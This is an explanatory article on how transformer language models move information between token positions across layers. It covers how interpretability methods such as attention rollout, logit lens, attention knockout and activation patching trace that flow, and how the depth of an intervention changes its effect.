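# Information flow between token positions across transformer layers, and how the depth of an intervention changes its effect

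## How a transformer carries information between token positions

A transformer language model is a neural network that reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability for every possible next token. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani et al., 2017) introduced the design for machine translation, and it became the basis of modern large language models. The model processes all the input tokens at once, each in its own column of computation, and only the attention steps move information between columns. When a model continues "The capital of Italy is" with "Rome", information about Italy has to move from the word "Italy" to the last token, where the model makes its prediction. Researchers want to know where in the network this happens, partly because they often try to change a model's behaviour by altering its internal values during a run. The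 same alteration can work at one layer and have no effect a few layers later, and the architecture explains much of this difference.

### Tokens, positions and layers

A transformer processes text as tokens, which can be whole words or fragments of words (*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, 2024). A token's position is its place in the input, counted from the left. The model is trained to predict each token from the ones before it. To write a paragraph, it predicts one token, appends it to the input and repeats.

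Before the first layer, the model looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token in a learned table. The lookup doesn't account for word order, so Vaswani and colleagues added a second vector that depends on the token's position. Many newer models instead rotate some of the vectors inside attention by an angle that depends on position. The token vectors pass through a stack of layers that share the same general layout but have separate parameters. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 and OLMo 3 models, open models from the Allen Institute for AI, have 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers, according to *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026). Larger models have more layers. Llama-3.1-70B has 80, and a Mistral model of about 123 billion parameters has 88, according to *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026). Comparisons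 across models therefore often use relative depth, the layer number divided by the total number of layers, which puts layer 16 of 32 and layer 40 of 80 both at 0.5.

The state $x_i^l$ is the vector that position $i$ holds after layer $l$. Each layer adds to the state rather than replacing it, so the state after layer 20 is the original token vector plus everything that twenty layers have added at that position. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this sum the residual stream and treat it as a communication channel between layers. One layer writes along certain directions of the vector, a later layer reads those directions, and what was written stays there until another layer cancels it. They note that space in the stream is limited, since the processing units of a single layer typically outnumber the stream's dimensions by four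 to one.

### One layer, step by step

A layer has two parts, attention and then a multilayer perceptron (MLP). Attention consists of several heads that run in parallel, 32 per layer in the 7B OLMo models. The equations below follow Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, with column vectors in place of their row vectors. Each head multiplies the incoming state at every position by three learned matrices, which gives a query, a key and a value:

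$$q_i = W_Q\,x_i^{l-1}, \qquad k_i = W_K\,x_i^{l-1}, \qquad v_i = W_V\,x_i^{l-1}$$

The head then compares the query of the reading position $i$ with the key of each position $j$ that it may read, and turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp\left(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_h}\right)}{\sum_{m \le i}\exp\left(q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d_h}\right)}$$

Here $d_h$ is the length of the query, 128 in a model with 32 heads and a width of 4,096. The output of the head at position $i$ is a weighted average of the values, passed through a fourth matrix:

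$$o_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, v_j$$

Suppose "The capital of Italy is" consists of five tokens, and in some head the query at "is" scores 3 (after division by $\sqrt{d_h}$) against the key at "Italy" and 0 against the other four keys. Since $e^3$ is about 20, softmax gives "Italy" a weight of 0.83 and each of the others about 0.04. Most of what the head adds at "is" therefore comes from the value at "Italy".

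The layer sums the outputs of its heads into the state and applies the MLP to the result:

$$m_i^l = x_i^{l-1} + \sum_h o_i^{l,h}, \qquad x_i^l = m_i^l + W_{\text{out}}\; g\left(W_{\text{in}}\, m_i^l\right)$$

The MLP expands the vector, applies a simple nonlinear function $g$ to each entry and projects the result back to the original width. After the top layer, one more matrix converts the state of the last position into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the same exponential formula turns the scores into probabilities. (These equations leave out normalization, a rescaling that also works on each position alone.)

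Attention is the only step that mixes positions. A second position $j$ appears only in the attention equations, while the MLP equations use only $i$ because, as Vaswani and colleagues specified, the same network runs separately at each position. In *Sightline*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) give a machine-checked proof that, in a standard decoder-only model, a small change at one position has exactly zero effect on another if no chain of attention links leads from the first to the second. A model without such links can do no better than guess each token from the one before. In *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) trained a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 this way, with the keys and values of all earlier positions set to zero. Its loss was 5.33, compared with 3.28 for the ordinary version, which is roughly the difference between an even choice among 206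 tokens and one among 27.

Many recent models also move information between positions through layers that fold the preceding text into a running memory of fixed size. *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (Tan, Shen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 59 model releases, describes a growing use of hybrids, which combine these layers with ordinary attention. Qwen3.5, for instance, repeats a pattern of three Gated DeltaNet layers, a type of linear attention, followed by one layer of full attention (*ArchSpace*, 2026). Information is harder to trace through the running memory than through ordinary attention. Xu and colleagues show that in one such design, Mamba2, a token can affect later positions by making older contents of the memory fade, even if nothing downstream reads the token itself.

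### Where a head reads and what it carries

In each attention head, the query and key matrices determine the weights $a_{ij}$, and so which positions a given position reads from, while the value and output matrices determine what information it receives. Elhage and colleagues call these pairs the QK circuit and the OV circuit, and they use a thought experiment to argue for analysing them separately. The model is run once to record every attention weight, then run again with those weights held fixed. In their models, which had at most two layers and no MLPs, the output of the second run is a linear function of the input tokens, so the only nonlinearity is in computing the attention weights. Full-size models have MLPs, which make the output nonlinear even when the attention weights are fixed, but each head can still be divided into the two circuits.

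In a one-layer model, the information an attention head carries from "keep" to a later word depends only on "keep". A head that raises the probability of "mind" after "keep … in" and of "bay" after "keep … at" must therefore also raise the probability of "bay" after "keep … in" and of "mind" after "keep … at". Elhage and colleagues frequently found errors of this kind.

The derivative of a head's output makes the two routes explicit. For an earlier position $j$ and a reading position $i$, with $\bar v_i$ for the weighted average of the values and $x_j$ for the normalized state that the head receives, Xu and colleagues obtain

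$$\frac{\partial o_i}{\partial x_j} = a_{ij}\, W_O\left[\,W_V + \frac{(v_j - \bar v_i)\, q_i^{\top} W_K}{\sqrt{d_h}}\,\right]$$

The first term in the brackets is a change in content. The second is a change in the key, which shifts attention towards or away from position $j$. Both terms are multiplied by the attention weight $a_{ij}$, so a small change has no effect through either term when that weight is zero.

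Attention weights do not reliably show how information flows between positions. Xu and colleagues prove that a head can put nearly all its weight on a position and pass on nothing from it, because the value and output matrices may cancel the content there. A position with almost no weight can also affect the output if its content changes, because new content produces a new key. In an example they construct, such a change raises a weight from about two billionths to nearly 1, which flips the output. Swapping one state for another is a large change of this kind, and it can cause information to flow between positions in ways that it did not in the original run.

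### The one-way rule

All the sums above run over $j \le i$, a restriction called the causal mask. Vaswani and colleagues implemented it by setting the scores of later positions to minus infinity, which makes their attention weights exactly zero. Without the mask, a model in training could attend to the token it has to predict.

Because of the causal mask, the states of earlier positions don't change as the text grows, so the model doesn't need to recompute them. It stores their keys and values from every layer in a key-value cache. As the model processes each new token through its layers, it adds that token's keys and values to the cache. *Trace as State* (2026) describes this procedure as updating a working state. With 32 layers, a width of 4,096 and separate keys and values for every head, the cache holds 262,144 numbers per token.

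Information moves rightward through the text and only upward through the layers. The keys and values of layer $l+1$ come from the states after layer $l$. Tirosh, Amos and Geva (2026), in *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision*, write the attention route as $x_i^l \to x_j^{l+1}$ for $j \ge i$. Later positions can therefore read information that first appears after layer $l$ only in layers above $l$. This holds even during generation, when earlier positions have finished all their layers before the new token arrives. Layer 10 at the new position still receives keys and values that come from layer-9 states. The output of layer 20 at an earlier position affects the cache entries of layers 21 and up, which layer 10 cannot access.

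Suppose a 32-layer model receives a prompt whose answer is the capital of the country where Dante was born, and the state at "Dante" first encodes "Italy" after layer 20. At most 12 layers, 21 to 32, can then move "Italy" to the last position. The useful window is shorter because the last position still has to turn "Italy" into "Rome". If the transfer happens in layer 30, only that layer's MLP and two further layers remain to do this. Also, not every layer in the window has a head whose query selects the right position and whose value matrix carries the right directions.

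Some designs reduce the number of layers that can read information from an earlier position. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a design in which three of every four layers can attend only within a window of 4,096 tokens, and the last layer always has full attention. In a 32-layer model with this design, the only layers above 20 that can directly read a token more than 4,096 tokens back are 24, 28 and 32. *YOCO++* (2026) describes a family of models in which the upper half of the layers reuses the keys and values of the middle layer. In a 32-layer model of that family, no later position can read a fact that forms at an earlier position after layer 20.

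Information can also travel in stages, from "Dante" to some word in between and from there to the end. Each stage takes at least one layer. Xu and colleagues estimate that in Qwen3-8B, a 36-layer model, the direct route carried a median of 71% of the effect of removing an input on prompts from real software.

### Two jobs for every state

Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2024), in *Attend First, Consolidate Later*, note that a state serves two purposes. It feeds the computation at its own position, which ends in a prediction of the next token, and it supplies the keys and values that later positions read. Training pushes on both. In the notation of Monea, Godey and colleagues (2026), in *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis*, with $\ell_j$ for the prediction loss at position $j$ and $\theta_i$ for the parameters as position $i$ uses them, the training signal that position $i$ contributes is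 proportional to

$$\nabla_{\theta_i}\ell_i \;+\; \sum_{j>i}\nabla_{\theta_i}\ell_j$$

where the first term is the position's own prediction and the sum is its usefulness to every later one.

Wu and colleagues tested how much models prepare states specifically for later positions by removing the training signal that rewards a position for helping later ones. On an artificial task that requires advance preparation, the resulting "myopic" models did little or no better than a model that always outputs zero. On ordinary text, myopic training raised GPT-2's loss only from 3.28 to 3.40, so later positions evidently got most of what they needed from features that earlier positions had computed for their own predictions. The increase in loss grew with model size in the Pythia models, tested up to 2.8 billion parameters, so preparing states specifically for later positions is probably more important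 in the larger models that people now study. The amount of preparation also varies with the task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) reports that states before the output share information with only the next few tokens on text from an artificial grammar, but with tokens much further ahead on path-finding problems.

Neither of two experiments suggests that the two jobs conflict severely at the model sizes tested. Monea and colleagues built a variant that gives each job its own stream of states, and it had a lower loss at all five sizes from 53 million to 1.7 billion parameters, by 0.042 at the smallest and 0.068 at the largest. Much of that gain came from the extra computing step that the variant takes per token, because its advantage was about 0.02 over a control with the same extra step but no separation. Wu and colleagues also found a gain of 0.02 when they trained a GPT-2 model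 only to make its own predictions and took the earlier states from a different, frozen model. The two experiments used different data and text lengths, so the agreement may be luck.

Except in a few experimental designs that feed deep states back directly, information can return from deep layers to shallow ones only through the tokens the model generates. Each generated token enters at the bottom of the next position, where every layer can use it. Tirosh and colleagues put the capacity of this narrow route at about 17 bits per token for a vocabulary of 100,000. If a 32-layer model writes "Dante was born in Italy" before it answers, "Italy" enters the next position at layer 0, and all 32 layers can process it.

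### What this means for an intervention

Researchers can intervene on a running model by overwriting a state with one from another run (a patch), adding a fixed direction to it (a steering vector), or changing the parameters that produce it (a weight edit). At an earlier position of the prompt, the model's next-token prediction isn't used, since the prompt already supplies that token. An intervention there can therefore affect the answer only through attention in the remaining layers. Replacing the state at "Italy" before layer 1 amounts to typing a different country, but replacing it after layer 32, the last layer, doesn't affect the answer because no attention remains to carry the change to other positions.

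Between those extremes, the architecture doesn't determine the outcome, which depends on the layers in which the trained model reads from the changed position. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz tested this with questions about capitals on three 32-layer models, replacing the state at "Italy" with the state at "France" from another prompt. The answer became "Paris" when they made the swap in the lower and middle layers, but stayed "Rome" when they made it in roughly the top third. A failed swap in the upper layers is therefore poor evidence about what the state contains, since the last position may already have finished reading from it.

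At the last position, by contrast, a replacement has more effect in later layers. The state there after layer 32 determines the prediction, so replacing it also replaces the answer. After a replacement at layer 5, attention can still bring in "Italy" again during the remaining 27 layers.

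## How the flow is measured, and what each measure misses

Swapping the state at "Italy" for the state at "France" is one of several ways to trace information between positions. Some methods only record quantities from a normal run, such as the attention weights. They take little compute and cover every position and layer at once, but a recorded quantity may have no influence on the answer. Other methods intervene during the run and measure how much the answer changes. These measure influence directly, but the intervention also changes other parts of the model's computation, sometimes in ways that hide its effect on the answer.

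### Attention weights, rollout and flow

The simplest method takes the attention weights $a_{ij}$ from a normal run, usually averages them over the heads of a layer, and treats a large weight as a strong flow from position $j$ to position $i$. This is reasonable in the first layer, where the incoming state at each position represents only its own token. In higher layers the states also contain information from other tokens, so a large weight on the fifth position doesn't mean the fifth token matters.

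Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, trained a six-layer transformer to predict whether the next verb in a sentence should be singular or plural. They scored each input word's importance by replacing it with a placeholder and recording how much the probability of the correct answer changed. The rank correlation between raw attention weights and these scores was 0.69 in the first layer, −0.11 in the third and 0.29 in the sixth.

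To correct for the mixing, they proposed attention rollout, which follows the weights down through all the layers. Rollout writes a layer's weights as a matrix $A$, in which row $i$ lists how much position $i$ reads from every position. Rollout then averages $A$ with the identity matrix $I$, which represents the part of the state that stays in place. The product of these averages over all layers estimates how much of each input token ends up at each position. For three tokens and two identical layers, the calculation might be:

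$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0.5&0.5&0\\0.2&0.6&0.2\end{pmatrix},\qquad \hat A=\tfrac12A+\tfrac12I=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0.25&0.75&0\\0.1&0.3&0.6\end{pmatrix}$$

$$\hat A\hat A=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0.4375&0.5625&0\\0.235&0.405&0.36\end{pmatrix}$$

According to the last row, 23.5% of the final state at position 3 comes from token 1. That share arrives by three paths. Position 3 can read token 1 in layer 1 and keep it through layer 2, which contributes 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06. It can also read token 1 from position 1 in layer 2, which contributes 0.1. Finally, position 2 can read token 1 in layer 1 and position 3 can then read position 2 in layer 2, which contributes the remaining 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.075.

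Lee and Clark (2026), in *On the Runway Cascade of Transformers for Language Modeling*, call the set of indirect paths between two positions their runway. They prove an upper bound on how strongly the state at position $d$ can respond to a small change at an earlier position $s$, $r$ layers below:

$$\left\|\frac{\partial x_d^{\,l+r}}{\partial x_s^{\,l}}\right\|\le C^r\,\Big[(I+A_{l+r})\cdots(I+A_{l+2})(I+A_{l+1})\Big]_{ds}$$

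Here $C$ is a constant and $A_k$ is the attention matrix of layer $k$. The product sums over the same paths as rollout, without the halving, so in the example the entry for tokens 1 and 3 is 0.94, of which 0.3 passes through token 2. Attention at position 3 can adjust only the direct paths separately, because a single weight applies to position 2's whole value vector, including whatever position 2 has absorbed from token 1. Longer distances between tokens allow more of these indirect paths. The formula gives an upper bound, and actual influence can be far below it.

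Attention flow, Abnar and Zuidema's other proposal, uses the same averaged weights but treats them as the capacities of pipes. It computes the largest flow the network allows between a state and an input token. A path carries only as much as its narrowest pipe, so token 1 in the example gets 0.1 + 0.25 + 0.1 = 0.45. It calculates each token's flow separately, so the results don't add up to 1.

| Estimate for position 3 | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
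|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention in layer 2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Rollout, attention only | 0.54 | 0.42 | 0.04 |
| Rollout, half attention and half identity | 0.235 | 0.405 | 0.36 |
| Rollout, one-fifth attention | 0.086 | 0.209 | 0.706 |
| Attention flow | 0.45 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

On the verb task, rollout's correlation with the importance scores reached 0.71 in the top layer, and flow's reached 0.70 as early as layer 3. The advantage nearly disappeared on a sentiment classifier, where neither method correlated above 0.14 with importance scores from gradients. Flow also takes more computation, which grows with the fourth power of the text length, compared with the square for rollout.

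Both experiments used models without a causal mask. In a decoder-only model, every position can read the first token, and repeated multiplication concentrates weight on it. In *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026) prove that if attention is given any fixed share, however small, the rollout at every position converges entirely on the first token as layers are added. Measured influence in real models doesn't converge this way, so they estimated attention's share separately for each layer from the geometry of what attention adds to the state. Over 30 combinations of model and dataset, the average distance between rollout and measured influence was 0.62 with attention only and 0.09 with the estimated shares. The usual share of one-half did about as badly as attention only. The comparison used averages over many texts, so it supports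 using rollout to describe which positions generally matter, but gives less reason to trust it on a single prompt.

### Attention sinks

Attention rollout and attention flow assume that attention to a position brings in content from it. But in many large models, most of the attention goes to a position that supplies very little content, called an attention sink. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) reports that almost 80% of the attention in Llama 3.1 405B on a typical prompt went to the first token, which is usually a marker placed at the start of every text.

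A head's attention weights must add up to 1, so when it has no information to move, it can put its weight on a sink. Barbero and colleagues examined a head in Gemma 7B that attends sharply to the previous token if that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise attends to the opening marker. The apostrophe's value vector was the longest in the sequence and the marker's was the shortest, so by default the head adds almost nothing to the state. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) traces how Llama 2 builds its sink. The first attention layer marks the first token, and a single neuron in a later layer responds by adding very large values to that token's state, which then attracts attention in the layers above.

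A sink still affects the computation. When Barbero and colleagues changed one word of a prompt for Gemma 7B, such as "greatest" to "best", the change spread much further through the other positions if they had removed the opening marker, which acts as a sink. This is partly because a head's attention weights must sum to 1. If a head puts 0.8 of its weight on the sink and 0.2 elsewhere, removing the sink makes every other weight five times as large.

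### Information flow routes

A method that includes the value vectors avoids the worst of the sink problem. Ferrando and Voita (2024), in *Information Flow Routes*, split each state $x$ into the vectors that add up to it: what was already there, what the MLP added, and what each head brought from each position. For a head, this last vector is the attention weight times the transformed value, so a large weight on a tiny value counts for little. They score each vector $y_j$ by how close it comes to the whole sum:

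$$\text{importance}(y_j,x)=\frac{p_j}{\sum_k p_k},\qquad p_j=\max\left(\|x\|_1-\|y_j-x\|_1,\;0\right)$$

where $\|\cdot\|_1$ adds up the absolute values of the entries. If $x=(4,1)$ is the sum of $(3,1)$ and $(1,0)$, the scores $p_j$ are 4 and 1, and the importances are 0.8 and 0.2. The procedure starts from the final state at the last position, keeps the contributions above a threshold such as 0.04, and repeats the step for the states they came from. The result is a map of the routes that fed one prediction.

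The method needs only one run of the model. On 50 prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", it took 5 seconds, while an automated search by patching took 8 minutes. The method recovered most of the attention heads that earlier patching work had found for this task, along with several general-purpose heads that also appear on the routes of other prompts.

The calculation treats the attention weights as constants, so it attributes nothing to a token that redirects a head towards another position without supplying content itself. A contribution can also make up a large part of a state without affecting the answer.

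### Reading a state as words

The logit lens takes a state from an intermediate layer and applies the model's final step to it, as if the remaining layers did not exist:

$$p_i^l=\text{softmax}\left(W_U\,x_i^l\right)$$

where $W_U$ is the matrix that turns a final state into scores for the vocabulary. The output is a list of likely tokens for every position and layer. If "Rome" heads the list at the last position after layer 24, the state there already encodes the answer in the form that the output step uses. A state can also encode "Rome" in some other form, which the lens would miss. Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024), in *Patchscopes*, note that its accuracy falls substantially in early layers. The tuned lens reduces the problem by first applying a learned map $A^l x+b^l$, which researchers fit separately for each layer on pairs of intermediate and final states.

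Patchscopes uses the model itself as the decoder. The researcher runs the original prompt, saves a state, and optionally transforms it. The researcher then runs a different prompt, replaces one of its states with the saved one, and lets the run continue. The second prompt determines what information is extracted. For example, if the saved state replaces the one at "X" in "The capital of X is", the continuation shows whether the model can derive a capital from it. Another prompt gives several examples of a word followed by the same word, so that the model names whatever the inserted state represents. From layer 10 upward, this repetition prompt recovered the model's eventual prediction better than either lens in four models of 6 to 13 billion parameters.

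Since the second prompt contains nothing else from the first, any information specific to the first prompt must have come from the saved state. But general knowledge may come from the layers after the insertion. If the saved state represents Italy and the output is "Rome", those layers may have retrieved the capital, as Ghandeharioun and colleagues acknowledge. Neither a lens nor a Patchscope tests whether the original run used what the state contains.

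### Attention knockout

Attention knockout tests whether a prediction depends on attention between two particular positions. In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) set the attention score between the two positions to minus infinity in every head across a window of consecutive layers, just as the causal mask does for later tokens. They moved the window up through the model and recorded the relative change in the probability of the original answer. A large drop means that the prediction depended on direct attention between those positions somewhere in the window.

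Knocking out attention between two positions leaves indirect paths between them open, so a small drop after knockout doesn't show that the earlier token is irrelevant. In the three-token example, blocking position 3 from reading token 1 in both layers changes its attention row from (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) to (0, 0.75, 0.25), because the remaining weights are rescaled to sum to 1. The rollout share of token 1 falls from 0.235 to 0.094, all of it through token 2.

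The width of the window limits how precisely knockout can locate a transfer. Geva and colleagues used windows of 9 layers in the 48-layer GPT-2 XL and 5 in the 28-layer GPT-J, about 18% of the depth in each. In GPT-2, cutting the last position off from the words that express the relation, such as "is owned by", had no significant effect when they blocked only one layer at a time. *Map the Flow* (2025) and *From Senses to Decisions* found similar results in models that also process video or sound. *Map the Flow* reports only marginal drops for single-layer windows but clear drops for windows of 5, 9 and 13 layers, because information can bypass a narrow block through neighbouring layers.

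Wide windows make it harder to tell at which layer a transfer happens. In *From Senses to Decisions* (2026), an 11-layer window spread the drop over so many layers that the plot no longer showed where the transfer ended, and the final window was 7 layers, a quarter of the model's 28. The problem is worse in small models. *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow* (2025), which applies knockout to models that use a running memory instead of attention, notes that a nine-layer window can cover 37.5% of the layers. With a window of that size, a peak at layer 30 is evidence of a transfer somewhere in layers 26 to 34. Wider windows also produce larger drops, so drop sizes from studies with different windows are not comparable.

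Attention sinks also inflate the effect. Geva and colleagues found that blocking the first position hurt the prediction regardless of which token was there. Blocking the subject of a sentence reduced the probability of the answer by up to 60%, but by at most 40% when they left the first position open. For the non-subject words in layers 5 to 20 of GPT-J, leaving it open shrank the drop from about 20% to less than 5%. The layers with the largest drops stayed roughly the same, so the estimates of depth are more reliable than the estimates of effect size.

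### Activation patching and causal tracing

Activation patching, the general form of the Italy–France swap, replaces an internal value in one run with the corresponding value from another. It can detect only what differs between the two prompts. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example "The Colosseum is in". Patching from "The Louvre is in" finds the states that represent the landmark, while patching from an Italian translation finds those that represent the language. Small differences in the choice of prompt can change the result. In a task where GPT-2 must continue "from the year 17YY to the year 17" with a later year, Ferrando and Voita found that the heads thought to compare numbers stood out when the contrast prompt used YY = 00, but not when it used YY = 01, which still requires a comparison.

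Patching can run in either direction between a clean prompt, which the model answers correctly, and a corrupted one, which it doesn't. Denoising copies a clean state into the corrupted run to test whether that state is sufficient to restore the right answer. Noising copies a corrupted state into the clean run to test whether the clean state was necessary.

Denoising and noising the same state can give different results. Suppose the answer requires two states, A and B. Denoising A alone does nothing because B is still corrupted, but noising A alone breaks the answer, so A is necessary but not sufficient. If either state is enough, denoising A restores the answer, but noising A does nothing because B still works, so A is sufficient but not necessary.

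*A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) formalises this point. In the model it analyses, component $i$ contributes $\beta_i\alpha_i(x)$ to the output on prompt $x$. Patching from prompt $A$ into prompt $B$ changes the output through $\beta_i\left(\alpha_i(x_A)-\alpha_i(x_B)\right)$, while the effect of removing the component depends on $\beta_i\alpha_i(x_B)$. In general, neither quantity bounds the other. If five components each carry enough of the difference to flip the answer, patching any one of them flips it, even if removing any one of them would leave the answer unchanged. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) objects on these grounds to papers that call a set of components "the mechanism" because patching it changes the output. Such a patch identifies one way to control the behaviour, and there may be others.

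Causal tracing is a form of denoising. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, run a prompt normally, run it again with random noise added to the vectors of the subject's tokens, and then repeat the noisy run while restoring one state to its clean value. With $P$, $P_*$ and $P_{*,\text{clean}}$ for the probability of the correct answer in the three runs, they define

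$$\text{total effect}=P-P_*,\qquad \text{indirect effect}=P_{*,\text{clean}}-P_*$$

In GPT-2 XL the total effect averaged 18.6 percentage points, and restoring the best single state in the middle layers, at the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 of them. Meng and colleagues used noise at three times the standard deviation of the token vectors, but Heimersheim and Nanda cite evidence that with slightly less noise, the model can still answer correctly without any restoration.

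In causal tracing, the state restored at layer 15 contains everything that layers 1 to 15 computed at that position from clean input, so a high score there could come from an essential step in any of those layers. The method finds layers where a position's state is sufficient to restore the prediction, whereas knockout finds the layers at which another position reads that state. The two methods can therefore peak at different depths without contradicting each other.

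The choice of output measure can also change the apparent depth. Heimersheim and Nanda patched GPT-2 medium, a 24-layer model, on "The Eiffel tower is located in the city of" and measured the output in several ways. The rank of the correct answer jumped around layer 15 and its probability around layer 17, while the difference between the scores of the right and wrong answers rose more gradually. Adding 2 to a token's score can raise its probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore prefer the score difference, but warn that it can improve just because a patch damages the model and lowers the wrong answer's score.

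### When later layers compensate

Tests of necessity assume that the rest of the model behaves the same when a component fails. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, tested this assumption in a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They measured each layer's direct effect on the answer by applying the output step to what the layer added at the last position. They then replaced the layer's output with values from other prompts and measured the total effect on the answer. The total should be at least as large as the direct effect, since later layers also lose an input, but it was smaller for most prompts and layers.

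Removing a layer and measuring the drop in the correct answer's score can understate what the layer contributed, because other layers change their own contributions in response. In one study, after attention layer 18 was removed, attention layer 20 raised the correct answer's score more than it had in the intact model. Some later MLPs that normally lowered the score also lowered it less. Heimersheim and Nanda put the compensation in that study at about 70% of the lost effect. At that rate, removing a component that adds 10 to the answer's score would lower the score by only 3.

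Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found such self-repair in several model families when they removed individual heads on ordinary text. The repair was usually incomplete, but it sometimes more than made up for the removed head. It varied so much between prompts that no fixed factor can correct for it. One cause is that removing a head can shrink the final state, and the normalization before the output step then scales up everything that remains.

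Layers also counteract each other when nobody intervenes. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, September 2026) used cosine similarity to compare what successive layers add to the state. This measure is 1 for vectors in the same direction, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for vectors in opposite directions. The similarity between neighbouring layers' additions averaged about −0.2 in Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2, mainly in the first two-thirds of the network. Layers further apart showed no such opposition, and neither did neighbouring layers in GPT-2 or Phi.

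Patrawala and colleagues then multiplied one layer's contribution by factors from 0 to 2 before the next layer received it. The next layer's opposition to that contribution grew almost in proportion. When the factor was 0, the next layer often added something that pointed in the same direction as the missing contribution, most strongly in the early layers. They also estimated how a layer responds to small changes along different directions of the state. The response was close to −1 along some of the directions that the previous layer used most, which nearly cancels the change. It was about +0.5 along others, which makes the change about 50% larger.

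Two patches of equal size in the same layer can thus have very different effects one layer later. Similarly, layer 13 may remove a word that the logit lens finds after layer 12. Much of the early knockout and causal tracing work used GPT-2, where this opposition between layers is absent, so its effect sizes may not carry over to Llama or Qwen models.

### States outside the normal range

An intervention can also put the model into a state that ordinary text would never produce. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* that this happens easily when a patch replaces only part of a vector. Suppose the natural states of some class fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin. Taking the first coordinate from the state (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is about 1.41 from the centre and so outside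 the disc, although both original states were in it. They prove that some combination of this kind falls outside nearly any shape the natural states might form, except a box aligned with the coordinates.

Three common techniques also produced unnatural states in practice: adding an average difference between two groups of states, rebuilding a state from a learned set of features, and swapping a learned subspace between prompts. In each case, the altered states were further from the natural ones than natural states were from each other. Swapping in a whole state from another prompt avoids the mismatch within the vector, but the surrounding states still come from the original prompt, and that combination may be just as unnatural.

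Some of these departures are harmless because later layers aren't sensitive to the direction in which the state moved, so their output doesn't change. Others activate a pathway that the model doesn't use on real text, which can change the answer as the researcher predicted, but for the wrong reason. Grant and colleagues built small artificial networks in which this happens. They also showed in a 7-billion-parameter model that penalizing unnatural states when learning which subspace to swap reduced the departure without lowering the success rate of the swaps. For simpler patches, Heimersheim and Nanda recommend taking the replacement from a closely matched prompt, which tends to keep the model nearer its normal range than setting values to zero.

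## What a token's state holds at each depth

As a token's state passes through the layers, attention adds information from other positions. Researchers call this change contextualization. The evidence is fairly consistent that in the first few layers, the model joins pieces of words and draws mostly on nearby tokens. Results for the middle layers conflict more, partly because studies measure different things.

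### Joining the pieces of a word

A tokenizer might split "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness". No single piece has the meaning of the whole word, and under the causal mask only the last piece can attend to all the others. The model therefore has to assemble the word's meaning at the last piece, a process researchers call detokenization.

In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) measured how much the second token of a two-token word attended to the first, using 5,571 such words in Llama2-7B, a 32-layer model. This attention peaked in layers 2 to 3 and then fell by up to about 90%. One-token words also attended to the token before them in the first layers, but with a much lower peak. In later layers, they attended to the preceding token more than the second tokens of two-token words did.

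Patching gives stronger evidence than attention weights, which can be misleading. In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) took words that Llama2-7B normally receives as one token and split them artificially, using the intact word as the reference for what the model should arrive at. They scored each split by the cosine similarity between the state at its last piece and the state of the intact word, near the top of the network. The split "po" + "or" scored 0.91 against "poor", while "err" + "or" scored only 0.48 against "error".

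Both splits end in "or", so any difference in the state at that last piece must come through attention. Busigin and Pinter copied the attention output at "or" from the "poor" run into the "error" run, one layer at a time, and measured how far the final state moved towards "poor". The patch closed 53% of the gap at layer 1 and did little at later layers. They number layers from zero, so layer 1 is the model's second layer, which fits the early attention peak.

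The effect is largely specific to word pieces. Ordinary pairs of words, such as "the cat" and "a cat", have no intact word to compare with, so Busigin and Pinter used the other run's final state as the target for both kinds of pair. By that measure, the same patch closed 50.8% of the gap for split words and 6.2% for ordinary pairs.

They also compared split words that share a first piece, such as "fo" in "folder" and "food". For these words, patching the attention output closed only 1% of the gap, while patching the MLP output of the same layer closed 53%. Attention thus delivers the first piece, and the MLP combines it with the second. When the combination fails, the model can treat the last piece as the start of a new word. After "advance" + "d", Llama2-7B predicted "raft" and "iet", which would complete the "d" as "draft" and "diet".

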